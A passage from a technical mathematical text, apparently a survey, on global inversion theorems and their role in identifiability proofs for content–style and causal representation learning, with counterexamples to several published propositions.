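Hadamard's theorem states that this is all that is missing. Let h be a local diffeomorphism from a connected space to a simply connected space of the same dimension. Then h is a diffeomorphism onto the whole target if and only if it is proper. According to *On global inverse and implicit functions* (2015), Jacques Hadamard conjectured the properness criterion, and Stefan Banach, Stanisław Mazur and Renato Caccioppoli proved it in the 1930s. De Marco, Gorni and Zampieri (1994), in *Global Inversion of Functions*, give an elementary proof,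 which shows injectivity as follows:

1. Suppose that z and z′ have the same features w. Connect them by a path in latent space. Its image under h is a closed loop that starts and ends at w.
2. The target is simply connected, so this loop can shrink to the point w through other loops that start and end at w.
3. For each of these loops, start at z and follow the local inverses of h along the loop. The result is a path in latent space, called the lift of the loop. The lift of the original loop is the original path, which ends at z′.
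4. As the loop shrinks, its lift changes continuously. The endpoint of the lift always has features w. Since h is locally injective, the latent points with features w lie apart from one another, so the endpoint cannot move away from z′.
5. In the end the loop stays at w, and its lift stays at z. The endpoint is therefore both z and z′, so the two points are the same.

Step 3 requires h to be proper. Otherwise, a lift may go to infinity or approach the boundary of the latent space before the loop is complete. If h is proper, the loop's preimage is compact. The lift stays in this preimage, so it comes arbitrarily close to some latent point, and the local inverse around that point continues the lift. The same argument shows that h is onto, because a path from a feature value that h reaches to any other can be lifted.

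The exponential map shows how the argument fails. It sends the path from (0, 0) to (0, 2π) to the unit circle. In the plane, this loop can shrink to the point (1, 0), but it must cross the origin to do so. As the loop approaches the origin, part of its lift tends to z₁ = −∞. Removing the origin from the target prevents the loop from shrinking to a point.

| Map | Proper? | Target simply connected? | Most preimages of one value |
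|---|---|---|---|
| Angle doubling on the circle | yes | no | 2 |
| (z₁² − z₂², 2z₁z₂) between planes without the origin | yes | no | 2 |
| Exponential map to the whole plane | no | yes | infinitely many |
| Map of the open square with determinant 2 | no | yes | 2 |
| Alpöge's polynomial map | no | yes | 3 |

A map h from n-dimensional Euclidean space to itself is proper if ‖h(z)‖ tends to infinity whenever ‖z‖ does. Ruzhansky and Sugimoto (2013), in *On global inversion of homogeneous maps*, recall W. B. Gordon's 1972 remark about the global inversion theorem that "most people do not believe it when they see it". The theorem is surprising because a condition on distant points makes a locally invertible map injective everywhere.

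Whether h is proper depends on the target. The logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is proper as a map from the line onto the interval (0, 1), but not as a map from the line to itself, because all its values lie between 0 and 1. *Existence of a unique, nondegenerate solution to parametrized systems* (2024) states the theorem for maps from Euclidean space to any open convex set. In that setting, h is proper if the features of an unbounded sequence of latents can converge only to the boundary of the set. For an encoder whose features lie in the open cube, the features must therefore approach the faces whenever the latents approach infinity or the edge of their domain. Uniform features do not guarantee this, as the two-to-one map of the square shows.

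A proper local diffeomorphism to a connected space has the same finite number of preimages at every value, even if the space has holes, because preimages cannot merge or leave the domain as the value varies. So if h is such a map and one feature value has exactly one preimage, h is injective. For example, a map from the circle to itself with a nonzero derivative is injective exactly when the feature goes round once as the latent goes round once.

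Ruzhansky and Sugimoto prove that, in three or more dimensions, a proper map of Euclidean space is injective even if it is not differentiable, or its Jacobian lacks full rank, at one point, provided that no other point has the same image as that point. The map (z₁² − z₂², 2z₁z₂) shows that this is false in the plane. The dimension matters because a loop around a missing point in the plane cannot be shrunk to a point without crossing the missing one, whereas in three or more dimensions there is room to move the loop past it.

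Papers in other fields check properness separately. To show that four probabilities determine four parameters, the econometrics paper *Identification in Multiple Treatment Models under Discrete Variation* (2023) assumes a full-rank Jacobian and then proves that the map from parameters to probabilities is proper. *Multi-Threshold Sampling* (2026) studies which parameters of a signal one can recover from the times at which the signal crosses fixed thresholds. It proves that if the Jacobian has full rank and the image is simply connected, the parameters are globally identifiable exactly when the map is proper.

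### Other sufficient conditions

If the latent space is compact and has no boundary, every continuous map from it is proper, because closed subsets of a compact space are compact. Full rank then implies injectivity whenever the target is simply connected and has the same dimension. This result applies when the latents and features lie on a sphere in three or more dimensions, but not when they lie on a circle or on a torus, which describes two independent angles. No full-rank map exists from a compact space without boundary to Euclidean space of the same dimension, because its image would be both open and compact. An encoder that represents two angles by two real-valued features must therefore lose rank somewhere.

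A locally injective map from a compact domain to a simply connected space can fail to be injective if the domain has a boundary. For example, the exponential map sends most points of the closed rectangle 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ z₂ ≤ 4π to the same place in the plane as another point.

**A bound on the inverse Jacobian.** Suppose the latents can take any value in n-dimensional space. De Marco and colleagues prove that h is a diffeomorphism onto the whole feature space if the norm of the inverse of J_h(z) is at most A + B‖z‖ for some constants A and B. This condition holds if h multiplies the length of every small step by at least some fixed positive factor.

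According to *On global inverse and implicit functions*, Hadamard already pointed out that a similar bound on the determinant is not enough when n > 1. A map can keep the same determinant while compressing one direction and stretching another. Alpöge's map does this along the escaping points above. Near ε = 0.01, where x ≈ 99, a change of one millionth in the feature b moves x by about 0.5, so the inverse Jacobian has a norm of at least 500,000. This norm grows like the cube of x, faster than the theorem allows.

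The theorem also requires the domain to be all of Euclidean space. On the rectangle above, the exponential map stretches every direction by a factor of at least 1 but is not injective.

**A positive definite symmetric part.** On a convex domain, h is injective if dᵀJ_h(z)d > 0 for every latent point z and every nonzero direction d. This condition says that the symmetric part of the Jacobian, (J_h + J_hᵀ)/2, is positive definite. The proof takes one line. For two different latent points z and z′ = z + d,

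d · (h(z′) − h(z)) = ∫₀¹ dᵀ J_h(z + td) d dt > 0,

so h(z′) and h(z) differ. Convexity ensures that the segment between the two points lies in the domain. For the exponential map, the symmetric part is exp(z₁) cos z₂ times the identity matrix, so the condition holds for z₂ between −π/2 and π/2. The map is in fact injective on strips up to four times as wide as the half-strip from 0 to π/2, so the condition is stricter than necessary. It also depends on how the features are oriented. Rotating the plane by 90 degrees is injective, but its symmetric part is zero. It is therefore enough that some fixed invertible matrix A makes the symmetric part of A J_h positive definite everywhere.

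The map h is injective if each feature is a strictly increasing or decreasing function of a different latent. It is also injective on a box if it has a triangular form in which the first feature depends only on z₁ and increases with it, the second depends on z₁ and z₂ and increases with z₂, and so on. The first feature then determines z₁, the second determines z₂ given z₁, and the remaining features determine the other latents in turn. The Darmois construction has this form when the latent density is positive on the box.

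David Gale and Hukukane Nikaido showed in 1965 that a map on a box is injective if all principal minors of its Jacobian are positive. These are the determinants of the blocks that remain after deleting some rows, possibly none, and the matching columns. For two latents, the condition requires each feature to increase with the latent of the same index and the full determinant to be positive. It is not enough for every feature to increase with every latent, since the map (z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₂) has this property but gives the same output whenever the sum is the same.

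**A criterion on balls.** De Marco and colleagues also treat a full-rank map on a ball around a latent point z₀. Suppose that, for every z in the ball,

(z − z₀) · J_h(z)⁻¹(h(z) − h(z₀)) ≥ 0.

Moving the features straight towards h(z₀) then never takes the latents further from z₀, so the lift of the segment stays inside the ball and ends at z₀. If two latent points had the same features, the lifts of the segment starting at each point would meet near z₀, where h is injective. Following the lifts backwards shows that the two points are the same. This criterion is useful for bounded latent domains, where the bound on the inverse Jacobian is not enough to prove global injectivity.

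If there is some c > 0 such that ‖h(z) − h(z′)‖ ≥ c‖z − z′‖ for every pair of latent points, then two different latent points cannot have the same features. This argument doesn't require a Jacobian, properness or any assumption about holes. The bound must hold for every pair because a bound on how h stretches small steps rules out shared features only for nearby points.

Like full rank, these conditions must come from the training objective or from assumptions about the latents and the encoder together. Arguments about ReLU encoders also require versions of the theorems for maps with kinks. *Around Efimov's differential test for homeomorphism* (2020) surveys several generalisations of Hadamard's theorem to such maps, including one that also bounds how fast the inverse can change.

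### Counting preimages

The determinant does contain global information if one integrates it. Let N(w) be the number of latent points with feature value w. For any map h with continuous first derivatives between spaces of the same dimension,

∫ |det J_h(z)| dz = ∫ N(w) dw.

The left side adds up the volumes of the images under h of all the small regions of latent space. The right side computes the same total in feature space, counting a region twice if h covers it twice. For example, the exponential map has determinant exp(2z₁), which integrates to 2π(e² − 1) ≈ 40.1 over the rectangle with z₁ between 0 and 1 and z₂ between 0 and 4π. The image is a ring of area π(e² − 1) ≈ 20.1, so the average number of preimages is 2.

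The formula also holds with weights. If q is the density of the features and p that of the latents, then

average of |det J_h(z)| q(h(z))/p(z) over the latents = average of N(w) over the features.

The left side is the average ratio of the determinant to the change-of-variables bound p(z)/q(h(z)). The bound is therefore exact almost everywhere if and only if almost every feature value that occurs has a single preimage.

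For a local diffeomorphism with a positive latent density, this implies that no two latent points have the same features. If two did, small regions around them would map to overlapping open sets, and N would be at least 2 on a set of positive volume. A full-rank h is therefore injective exactly when the average ratio is 1. If h is also proper, N is the same whole number everywhere, so an average below 2 is enough to show that h is injective.

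When latents and features are both uniform on the unit cube, the ratio is the determinant. Full rank alone gives an average determinant of at least 1, while injectivity requires that average to equal 1. In the two-to-one map of the square, the determinant is 2. The average of its logarithm, log 2, is the information lost. This is one bit, because each feature vector could have come from either of two latent points.

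The formula can also detect folds that are not visible in the feature density. For |z| on (−1, 1), the absolute slope integrates to 2, but the image has length 1, so a value in the image has two preimages on average. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) extends the formula for the feature density to piecewise affine maps with full rank in each region. The density at a feature value is then a sum with one term for each region whose image contains that value.

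None of this can be computed from the features alone, because the integral requires J_h and therefore the true latents. In a simulation, where the latents are known, one can estimate the average ratio from random samples, but the samples may miss a small region where h is many-to-one.

### Proposition 5 of Zimmermann and colleagues

Some identifiability proofs pass from local to global injectivity by citing Proposition 5 of Zimmermann and colleagues. Let h be a differentiable map from latents to features, where both spaces are simply connected, oriented manifolds without boundary. According to the proposition, h is a bijection if the densities of the latents and the features are both positive and finite everywhere.

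The printed proof first derives a nonzero Jacobian determinant from the densities, using the same argument as the change-of-variables bound. The next step is the claim that h is proper. The last step applies a theorem of Ruzhansky and Sugimoto, a version of Hadamard's theorem that requires the map to be proper.

The mistake is in the middle part. To show that h is proper, the proof combines three facts:

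- The preimage of a closed set under a continuous map is closed.
- A continuous function on a compact set is bounded.
- The compact subsets of Euclidean space are those that are closed and bounded.

The second fact concerns images of compact sets, but properness requires preimages of compact sets to be bounded, which the proof never shows. The same reasoning would imply that every continuous map from the real line to itself is proper. The arctangent is a counterexample, because its values all lie between −π/2 and π/2, so the preimage of the compact interval [−2, 2] is the whole line.

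The proposition itself is also false. The two-to-one map of the open square is almost a counterexample, since it takes uniform latents to uniform features. But the map misses the centre of the square, so the sum over preimages gives a density of 0 there. The next example avoids this problem.

Treat two latents as one complex number z = z₁ + iz₂, and let

E(z) = ∫₀ᶻ exp(t²) dt.

The complex derivative of E is exp(z²), which is never zero. As a map of the plane, E has Jacobian determinant |exp(z²)|² = exp(2z₁² − 2z₂²), which is positive everywhere. Let the latent density p be proportional to exp(−|z|⁴). The plane is simply connected and has no boundary, so all the conditions on the latents and the map hold.

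**E is not injective.** E(0) = 0, but E is also zero at the four points with z₁ ≈ ±1.881 and z₂ ≈ ±1.451. (These are the first complex zeros of the error function, turned by 90 degrees.)

**E is onto.** By Picard's theorem, a non-constant function that is complex-differentiable on the whole plane misses at most one value. E takes the value 0 at z = 0. If E missed a nonzero value w, it would also miss −w, because E(−z) = −E(z), and so it would miss two values, which contradicts the theorem.

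**The feature density is positive and finite.** At a feature value w, it is the sum of

p(z)/|E′(z)|², which is proportional to exp(−|z|⁴ − 2z₁² + 2z₂²),

over all z with E(z) = w. Every term is positive, and there is at least one because E is onto. The sum may have infinitely many terms, but Jensen's formula from complex analysis shows that the number of preimages within distance R of the origin grows no faster than a multiple of R². A term at distance R is at most a constant times exp(−R⁴ + 2R²), which shrinks far faster than that, so the sum converges. The density is even continuous, since the distant terms are uniformly small for all w in a bounded region.

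E therefore satisfies every condition of Proposition 5 and is not a bijection. What it lacks is properness. On the imaginary axis,

E(iy) = i ∫₀ʸ exp(−s²) ds,

which stays between −0.886i and 0.886i however large y becomes. The preimage of this short segment contains the whole axis. The failure would also be very hard to see in data. At the feature value 0, the four extra preimages add only about 3 parts in 10¹⁵ to the density.

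The proposition becomes true if h is also assumed to be proper, provided that h has continuous first derivatives and the feature density is locally bounded. On a sphere in three or more dimensions, h is automatically proper because the sphere is compact, so the conclusion holds. Zimmermann and colleagues state a corollary for all hyperspheres, but angle doubling is a counterexample on the circle, which is the hypersphere in two dimensions. On an open cube, one must also assume that the features approach the boundary whenever the latents do.

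The main theorems of Zimmermann and colleagues rely on distance preservation rather than Proposition 5, which belongs to a later addition on the effects of the uniformity term. On the sphere, h preserves dot products up to a constant factor at the optimum. If h(z) = h(z̃), then z · z̃ equals z · z = 1, and two unit vectors with dot product 1 are identical. For convex regions, h preserves distances up to a constant factor, so it is injective. Zimmermann and colleagues then use a theorem by Piotr Mankiewicz to show that h is affine.

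The paper's list of revisions includes corrected notation and a simpler proof of another proposition, but no change to this one. Later work continued to use it. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues on shared latents uses it, and *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) applies it to features in the open cube, the setting of the two-to-one map of the square. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) cites it to explain why a learned image generator should be bijective even though training does not enforce this.

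*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* originally claimed global recovery in the same way as the previous papers. The revised version corrects this by restating the two main theorems as local recovery for almost all latent points and treating global recovery separately, under additional conditions.

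## Separating shared latents from changing ones

Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the best-known complete use of the Jacobian argument, which proves recovery of only part of the latent vector. They study encoders trained on pairs of views, such as a photograph and a recoloured copy, and prove that features which agree within every pair recover the latents that the two views share.

### The content and style model

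Both views come from the same mixing function, x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃). The content c has the same value in both views, while the style s may change. For each pair, a random subset A of the style variables changes and the rest stay fixed. A colour distortion, for instance, changes an object's hue but not its position. The theorems make three assumptions:

1. The latent space is a product C × S of open, connected sets, and f is a diffeomorphism onto the set of observations.
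2. The latents have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere.
3. Every style variable belongs to some subset A that occurs with positive probability. Given A, the new style values have a smooth density that is positive in a neighbourhood of the old ones.

The third assumption does not require any style variable to change on its own. Comparing two altered copies instead of an original and a copy also helps. If each alteration changes a given style variable with probability 1/2, two independently altered copies differ in it with probability 3/4.

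Content c and style s may be dependent, and content may even cause style. A probe can therefore predict style fairly well from an encoder that outputs only content. For example, if s equals c plus independent noise with the same variance as c, then c explains half the variance of s.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove three theorems, which all conclude that the content features ĉ are an invertible function of c:

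| Theorem | What is trained | What holds at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | A generative model of pairs with the same content and style structure | The model matches the density of the pairs |
| 4.3 | A smooth invertible encoder with n features | The first n_c features agree within pairs |
| 4.4 | A smooth encoder with n_c features between 0 and 1 | All features agree within pairs and are uniform |

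The optimum is attainable in each case. The true inverse f⁻¹ attains it in Theorem 4.3, and the Darmois construction applied to the content attains it in Theorem 4.4. In Theorem 4.2, the model's pairs share their content features by construction, so if the model's density matches that of the real pairs, the real pairs share them too.

### Why aligned features cannot depend on style

Let ĉ = h_c(c, s). At the optimum, h_c(c, s) = h_c(c, s̃) for almost every pair. Suppose some component φ of h_c has a nonzero partial derivative with respect to a style variable s_l at a point (c*, s*).

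1. The derivative is continuous, so it keeps its sign on a small box around (c*, s*). Inside the box, φ is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in s_l.
2. Take two style vectors in the box that differ only in s_l, one slightly above s_l* and one slightly below. With content c*, they give different values of φ.
3. The difference φ(c, s) − φ(c, s̃) is a continuous function of c, s and s̃, so it stays nonzero when all three move a little.
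4. Choose a subset A that contains s_l and occurs with positive probability. Given A, the possible triples (c, s, s̃) are those in which the styles outside A agree, and the triple from step 2 is one of them. The density of the new style values is positive at s̃ = s = s* and continuous in both arguments, so it is positive near this triple if the box is small enough. The latent density is positive almost everywhere. The misaligned pairs therefore have positive probability, which contradicts alignment.

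So ∂ĉ/∂s = 0 everywhere. Because S is connected, ĉ takes the same value for all styles, and we can write ĉ = h_c(c).

A zero derivative with respect to style rules out dependence on style only if the set of style values is connected. For example, a brightness variable might take values in (0, 1) for night scenes and in (2, 3) for day scenes, with alterations that never turn night into day. A feature that equals 0 at night and 1 by day then has zero derivative everywhere and the same value for both members of every pair, yet it depends on style.

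### The content block of the Jacobian

In Theorems 4.2 and 4.3, h maps (c, s) to (ĉ, ŝ), where ŝ stands for the remaining features. With ∂ĉ/∂s = 0, the Jacobian is block triangular. Its first block row is (∂ĉ/∂c, 0) and its second is (∂ŝ/∂c, ∂ŝ/∂s). The determinant of such a matrix is the product of the determinants of its diagonal blocks:

det J_h = det(∂ĉ/∂c) · det(∂ŝ/∂s).

If h is a diffeomorphism, the left side is nonzero, so both factors on the right are nonzero. The content block ∂ĉ/∂c therefore has full rank, and h_c is invertible near each point.

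Von Kügelgen and colleagues write only that h_c inherits invertibility from h, but showing that h_c is globally injective takes one more step. The inverse of a block-triangular matrix is block triangular in the same way, so ∂c/∂ŝ = 0. Because the style space is connected, c stays constant as ŝ varies over it with ĉ fixed, so each value of ĉ corresponds to a single value of c.

This step needs h to reach every combination of ĉ and ŝ. An encoder that is merely injective may not. Let c₁ lie in (0, 1), c₂ in (0, 4π) and s in (0, 1), and let

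h(c₁, c₂, s) = (exp(c₁) cos c₂, exp(c₁) sin c₂, c₂ + s).

The determinant is exp(2c₁), which is never zero. The map is injective because the first two features determine c₁, and determine c₂ up to a multiple of 2π, and the third feature then determines the multiple. The first two features do not depend on style, so they agree within every pair. But they are the same for c₂ and c₂ + 2π, so they do not determine the content.

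The image of this map is a spiral ramp with two turns. For almost every pair of content features that occurs, the possible values of ŝ form two separate intervals, one for each turn. The content differs between the two intervals.

Theorem 4.3 excludes the ramp by requiring the encoder to map onto the same product space C × S. A smooth invertible map of the whole three-dimensional space can bend a box into this ramp, so an invertible architecture alone does not guarantee that the aligned features recover the content.

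Theorem 4.3 also requires only that the encoder be smooth and invertible, not that its inverse be smooth, so it allows h(c, s) = (c³, s), whose Jacobian has a zero content block at c = 0. Even when this block is zero, the map from c to ĉ is still injective. For each content value, the possible values of ŝ form an open set, by invariance of domain. If two content values shared the same ĉ, their open sets would be disjoint, and the connected style space would split into disjoint open pieces, which is impossible.

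### What the entropy term must supply

The encoder in Theorem 4.4 outputs only n_c features and no ŝ, so h has no square Jacobian to factor. The proof instead uses the density bound to establish full rank. This bound applies to the content alone, because the aligned features depend only on c and are uniform on the cube.

It remains to show that the map is injective. With a single content variable, this follows because a function with a nonzero derivative on an interval is strictly monotonic. With two or more, von Kügelgen and colleagues cite the bijection result of Zimmermann and colleagues, which holds only if the map is also proper.

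The loss does not make the map proper. If the content c is uniform on the open unit square, an encoder that recovers c and then applies the two-to-one map from the previous section reaches the minimum loss of zero, but its features do not determine c. Theorem 4.4 is therefore false as stated for two or more content variables, and properness has to be added as an assumption.

Other ways of preventing constant features give even weaker guarantees. The Barlow Twins method penalises correlations between features instead of rewarding entropy. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that every minimiser of their loss also minimises the Barlow Twins loss, but that the reverse may not hold. Uncorrelated features can have an unbounded density, or no density at all, and in either case the bound on the determinant cannot be derived.

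### One content variable and one style variable

Let c and s be independent and uniform on (0, 1), and let s̃ be a fresh draw from the same distribution. Two sensors read x = (c + s, s), and the other reading in the pair is (c + s̃, s̃). The encoder x₁ − x₂ outputs c for both readings, so it is perfectly aligned. The encoder x₁ − 0.9x₂ outputs c + 0.1s for the first and c + 0.1s̃ for the second, and the average squared difference is 0.01/6, or about 0.0017.

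Dependence on style can be much harder to notice. Suppose a feature equals c when s ≤ 0.9 and c + (s − 0.9)² when s > 0.9. Its derivative with respect to s is 0.1 at s = 0.95. The feature takes different values within every pair that has s above 0.95 and s̃ between 0.9 and 0.95. Such pairs have probability 0.0025, so the proof excludes this encoder. But its alignment loss is only 0.0000038, which most people would accept as zero at the end of training.

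For Theorem 4.3, consider a complete encoder with

h(c, s) = (c², s^(1+c)),

which maps the open unit square one-to-one onto itself. At c = 0.5 and s = 0.25, its Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (−0.173, 0.75). The determinant is 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. The first feature is an invertible function of the content. The second mixes content with style, which the theorem allows.

Theorem 4.4 is more restrictive in this example. The density bound requires the feature's slope to be at least 1 in absolute value, but the feature must stay within an interval of length 1. The slope is therefore either 1 or −1 throughout, so the only solutions are ĉ = c and ĉ = 1 − c.

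### Style that does not change freely

If the style variable is the same in both members of every pair (s̃ = s), the feature ĉ = s is aligned and uniform, so it minimises the loss in Theorem 4.4 even though it contains no content. A style variable that never changes within a pair acts as another content variable, whatever the researcher intended, and an encoder with n_c features may return any mixture of the n_c + 1 shared variables that minimises the loss.

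Changing a style variable isn't enough to separate it from the shared latents, because some function of it may stay the same. Let s be an object's horizontal position, between −1 and 1, and suppose the alteration either leaves the image alone or mirrors it, so that s̃ is s or −s. Then s² is the same in both images of every pair, although its derivative is nonzero almost everywhere. The third assumption excludes this alteration because the new position has no density around the old one. Similarly, if two style variables always shift by the same amount, their difference never changes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that image alterations tend to change several latents in a correlated way.

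They also point out that an alteration can produce images that f cannot generate. Colour distortion typically changes colour in three dimensions, whereas their rendered scenes vary only in hue. The distorted image x̃ then does not equal f(z̃) for any z̃, and the encoder may pick up other properties that survive the distortion instead of the intended content.

### The wrong number of content features

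If the encoder has fewer features than there are content variables, ĉ cannot be injective, and alignment does not determine which lower-dimensional mixture of those variables the encoder keeps. If it has more features than content variables, the result depends on the loss.

Take the same two latents and train an encoder with two features under the loss of Theorem 4.4. If both features depended only on c, they would lie on a curve, and their entropy would be minus infinity. Let the first feature be c and the second 1/2 + b(s − 1/2), where b lies between 0 and 1. The loss is

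b²/6 − log b,

which is 0.735 at b = 0.5 and falls to its minimum of 0.167 at b = 1. Within this family, the best encoder therefore writes out the style in full. Von Kügelgen and colleagues observed the same tendency in simulations and give the same reason, that encoding style raises the entropy.

Without an entropy term, an invertible encoder can reduce the alignment loss by shrinking the style instead of discarding it. If its second feature is εs, where s is the style, the alignment loss is ε²/6. This can be made as small as desired, yet the style remains fully recoverable for every ε > 0. A small alignment loss therefore doesn't show that the encoder has discarded the style unless something fixes the scale of the features.

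Fitting a generative model can in principle reveal the error. The pairs in this example have three degrees of freedom (c, s and s̃). A model with two freely changing style variables and no content would generate pairs with four degrees of freedom, so it could not match the data.

### Invariances other than equal values

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) replaces the requirement that a block of latents have equal values across observations with the requirement that the block keep some known property. In the content and style model, this property is the block's value. When an experimenter intervenes on one causal variable, the variables that it does not influence change from sample to sample but keep their distribution. In a time series, the unaffected variables keep their distribution given the previous state. The paper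 proves that features recover the block up to a diffeomorphism if they preserve the property and retain all the information in the block. It lists 30 existing results as special cases.

The property has to be strong enough to isolate the block. Suppose two latents are always positive and the known property of z₁ is its sign. The feature z₁ + z₂ is also positive, so it keeps the property without isolating z₁. Yao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that any smooth function of the latents that depends on a variable outside the block breaks the invariance. The derivative argument proves this for pairs with equal values, but the general theorem assumes it, so it still has to be established for each new application.

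The step to a diffeomorphism also has a gap, because a map can retain all the information about its input without having full rank everywhere, or even being injective. The map c ↦ c³ is invertible, but its derivative is zero at c = 0. The map (c₁, c₂) ↦ (c₁, c₁c₂) is smooth, and its output determines both variables with probability one if they have a joint density, but it sends the whole line c₁ = 0 to a single point.

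Yao and colleagues also show that the variables outside the block are not identified in general. Let f be the identity on two latents and let z₁ be the invariant one. The features

(h₁(z₁), z₂ − z₁),

with h₁ any invertible function, retain everything, and a decoder that adds z₁ back reproduces the observations exactly. If h₁ is smooth, the Jacobian has rows (h₁′(z₁), 0) and (−1, 1). It has the required triangular form, and the zero in the corner protects only the first feature. Nothing constrains the −1 below it.

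Yao and colleagues then state that an invertible encoder does identify the changing variables if they are independent of the invariant block. Their own counterexample contradicts this, because it works whether or not z₁ and z₂ are independent. The learned blocks must also be independent of each other, a condition that z₂ − z₁ violates. Adding this condition is enough for a single changing variable but not for two. For example, if s is a pair of independent standard normal variables, rotating it by an angle that depends on c leaves its distribution the same for every c, so the rotated pair is independent of c even though it was computed using c.

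### Orthogonal content and style directions

*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* covers the remaining case with a geometric assumption, and also needs no paired observations. The data come from several domains, such as handwritten digits on differently coloured backgrounds, which share a content distribution but have different style distributions. The main assumption is that small changes in content and small changes in style move the observation in perpendicular directions. Training imposes the same requirement on the learned decoder f̂.

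Suppose that the content features are already a function of c alone. Then f(c, s) = f̂(ĉ(c), ŝ(c, s)). Differentiating with respect to s gives

∂f/∂s = (∂f̂/∂ŝ)(∂ŝ/∂s).

If ∂f/∂s has full rank, the true and the learned style directions span the same subspace of observation space. Differentiating with respect to c gives

∂f/∂c = (∂f̂/∂ŝ)(∂ŝ/∂c) + (∂f̂/∂ĉ)(∂ĉ/∂c).

When both sides are projected onto the style subspace, the left side is zero by assumption and the last term is zero by the training constraint, so (∂f̂/∂ŝ)(∂ŝ/∂c) = 0. The first factor has full rank, so ∂ŝ/∂c = 0, and the Jacobian of h is now block diagonal. If the content domain is connected, h has the form (ĉ(c), ŝ(s)). If h is also injective, so are ĉ and ŝ.

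The decoder in the counterexample of Yao and colleagues fails this test because, with h₁ the identity, its two directions, (1, 1) and (0, 1), meet at 45 degrees rather than at a right angle. The sensors x = (c + s, s) fail for the same reason, although they are a valid mixing function. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the observations are measured, and rescaling one sensor can change the answer. If the true directions deviate from a right angle by at most ξ, the derivative of ŝ with respect to c is at most sin ξ times the norm of ∂f/∂c, divided by the smallest singular value of ∂f̂/∂ŝ.

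The weaker part of the theorem recovers the content. The content features ĉ have the same distribution in every domain, so the set of latent points with ĉ in a given region has the same probability in every domain. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* assumes that a set of positive probability can have the same probability in every domain only if membership in the set depends on c alone. Under this assumption, ĉ cannot depend on s.

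With continuous latents and finitely many domains, this assumption cannot hold. For example, suppose c is a single variable independent of s. The set of points where either c is below its median and s > 0, or c is above its median and s ≤ 0, has probability 1/2 in every domain, whatever the style distributions are.

The problem is substantive. Let the content be a pair of independent standard normal variables that is independent of a single style variable s, and let ĉ be the content rotated by the angle s. The features ĉ and ŝ = s have the same joint distribution as the true latents in every domain, so the matching decoder reproduces all the data, but ĉ depends on style. The orthogonality constraint would exclude this solution. But the published proof uses orthogonality only for the style, and according to its robustness result, imperfect orthogonality leaves the content unaffected.

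### Recovering the block that changes

In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) aim to recover the opposite block, the latents whose distribution changes. Their data come from one reference environment and K others, each of which changes the distribution of some latents given their direct causes. The active block consists of the m latents whose conditional distribution changes in at least one of these K environments.

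For each environment, take the log-ratio of its latent density to the reference density, and let the gradients of these K log-ratios be the columns of an n-by-K matrix D(z). Two conditions replace the usual demand for interventions on single variables:

- **Ancestral closure:** every direct cause of an active latent is itself active. The rows of D for all other latents are then zero.
- **Collective rank diversity:** D has rank m at almost every latent point.

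Let z₁ be normal with mean 0, let z₂ given z₁ be normal with mean z₁, and let z₃ be independent of both, all with variance 1. If an environment raises the mean of z₁ by a and the mean of z₂ given z₁ by b, its column of D is (a − b, b, 0). The shifts (1, 1) and (1, −1) give the columns (0, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), so D has rank 2 even though both environments change both z₁ and z₂. The shifts (1, 1) and (2, 2) give proportional columns, so the condition fails.

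Training has to achieve exact reconstruction and confine the nonzero entries of D̂, the corresponding matrix for the features, to m rows. Changing coordinates does not change a density ratio, so the chain rule gives D̂ = (J_h⁻¹)ᵀD. Each row of D̂ outside the chosen m is zero, and it is also a linear combination of the m active rows of D, with coefficients ∂zᵢ/∂ẑ_j, where zᵢ is an active latent and ẑ_j is the feature for that row. The active rows are linearly independent, so all these coefficients are zero. J_h⁻¹ is therefore block triangular, and so is J_h. The determinant factors as before, so the active block has full rank.

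Ancestral closure cannot simply be dropped. If the only environment shifts z₂ given z₁, the log-ratio is b(z₂ − z₁) − b²/2. An encoder that outputs z₂ − z₁, z₁ and z₃ then confines D̂ to a single row, but the feature in that row, z₂ − z₁, is not a function of z₂ alone.

For the global step, Acartürk and colleagues obtain the inverse from the triangular form, since the active latents do not vary with the other features. They assume that h is a diffeomorphism from n-dimensional space onto itself. Exact reconstruction guarantees only that h is injective with full rank, which the spiral ramp shows is not enough. Suppose f squashes three real-valued latents into the box from that example, the encoder is the spiral map, and the environments alter the first two latents. Reconstruction is exact and D̂ has only two nonzero rows, but the two chosen features take the same values at active latents one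 full turn apart. The theorem becomes correct if the features fill all of n-dimensional space, or more generally if the other features range over a connected set whenever the active ones are held fixed.

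## What an invertible map leaves undetermined

When every step of the Jacobian argument holds, h is a diffeomorphism, and the features together contain exactly the information in the latents. This constrains any single feature very little. Any smooth function with a nonzero gradient at a given latent point can be the first feature of a map that is invertible near that point, because n − 1 other features can always be chosen to complete the map.

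Data alone cannot determine which invertible map relates the learned latents to the true ones. For any invertible v, the decoder f∘v with latents v⁻¹(z) produces the same observations as f with latents z, because f(v(v⁻¹(z))) = f(z). Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, distinguish two ways to resolve this ambiguity: restricting the decoder, or adding structure to the distribution of the latents.

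### The Darmois construction

The simplest assumption about the distribution is that the latents are statistically independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for independent features, and for linear mixtures it recovers the latents up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. ICA fails for nonlinear mixtures because of the construction that Darmois published in 1952. Earlier sections applied this construction to the latents, but it also works on the observations, without knowing f.

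For two observed variables, the construction defines

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁) and y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

The first feature is uniform on (0, 1). The second is uniform on (0, 1) for every value of x₁, so it is independent of the first. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) reviews the general 1999 proof by Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen, which resembles the Gram–Schmidt method for making vectors perpendicular one at a time.

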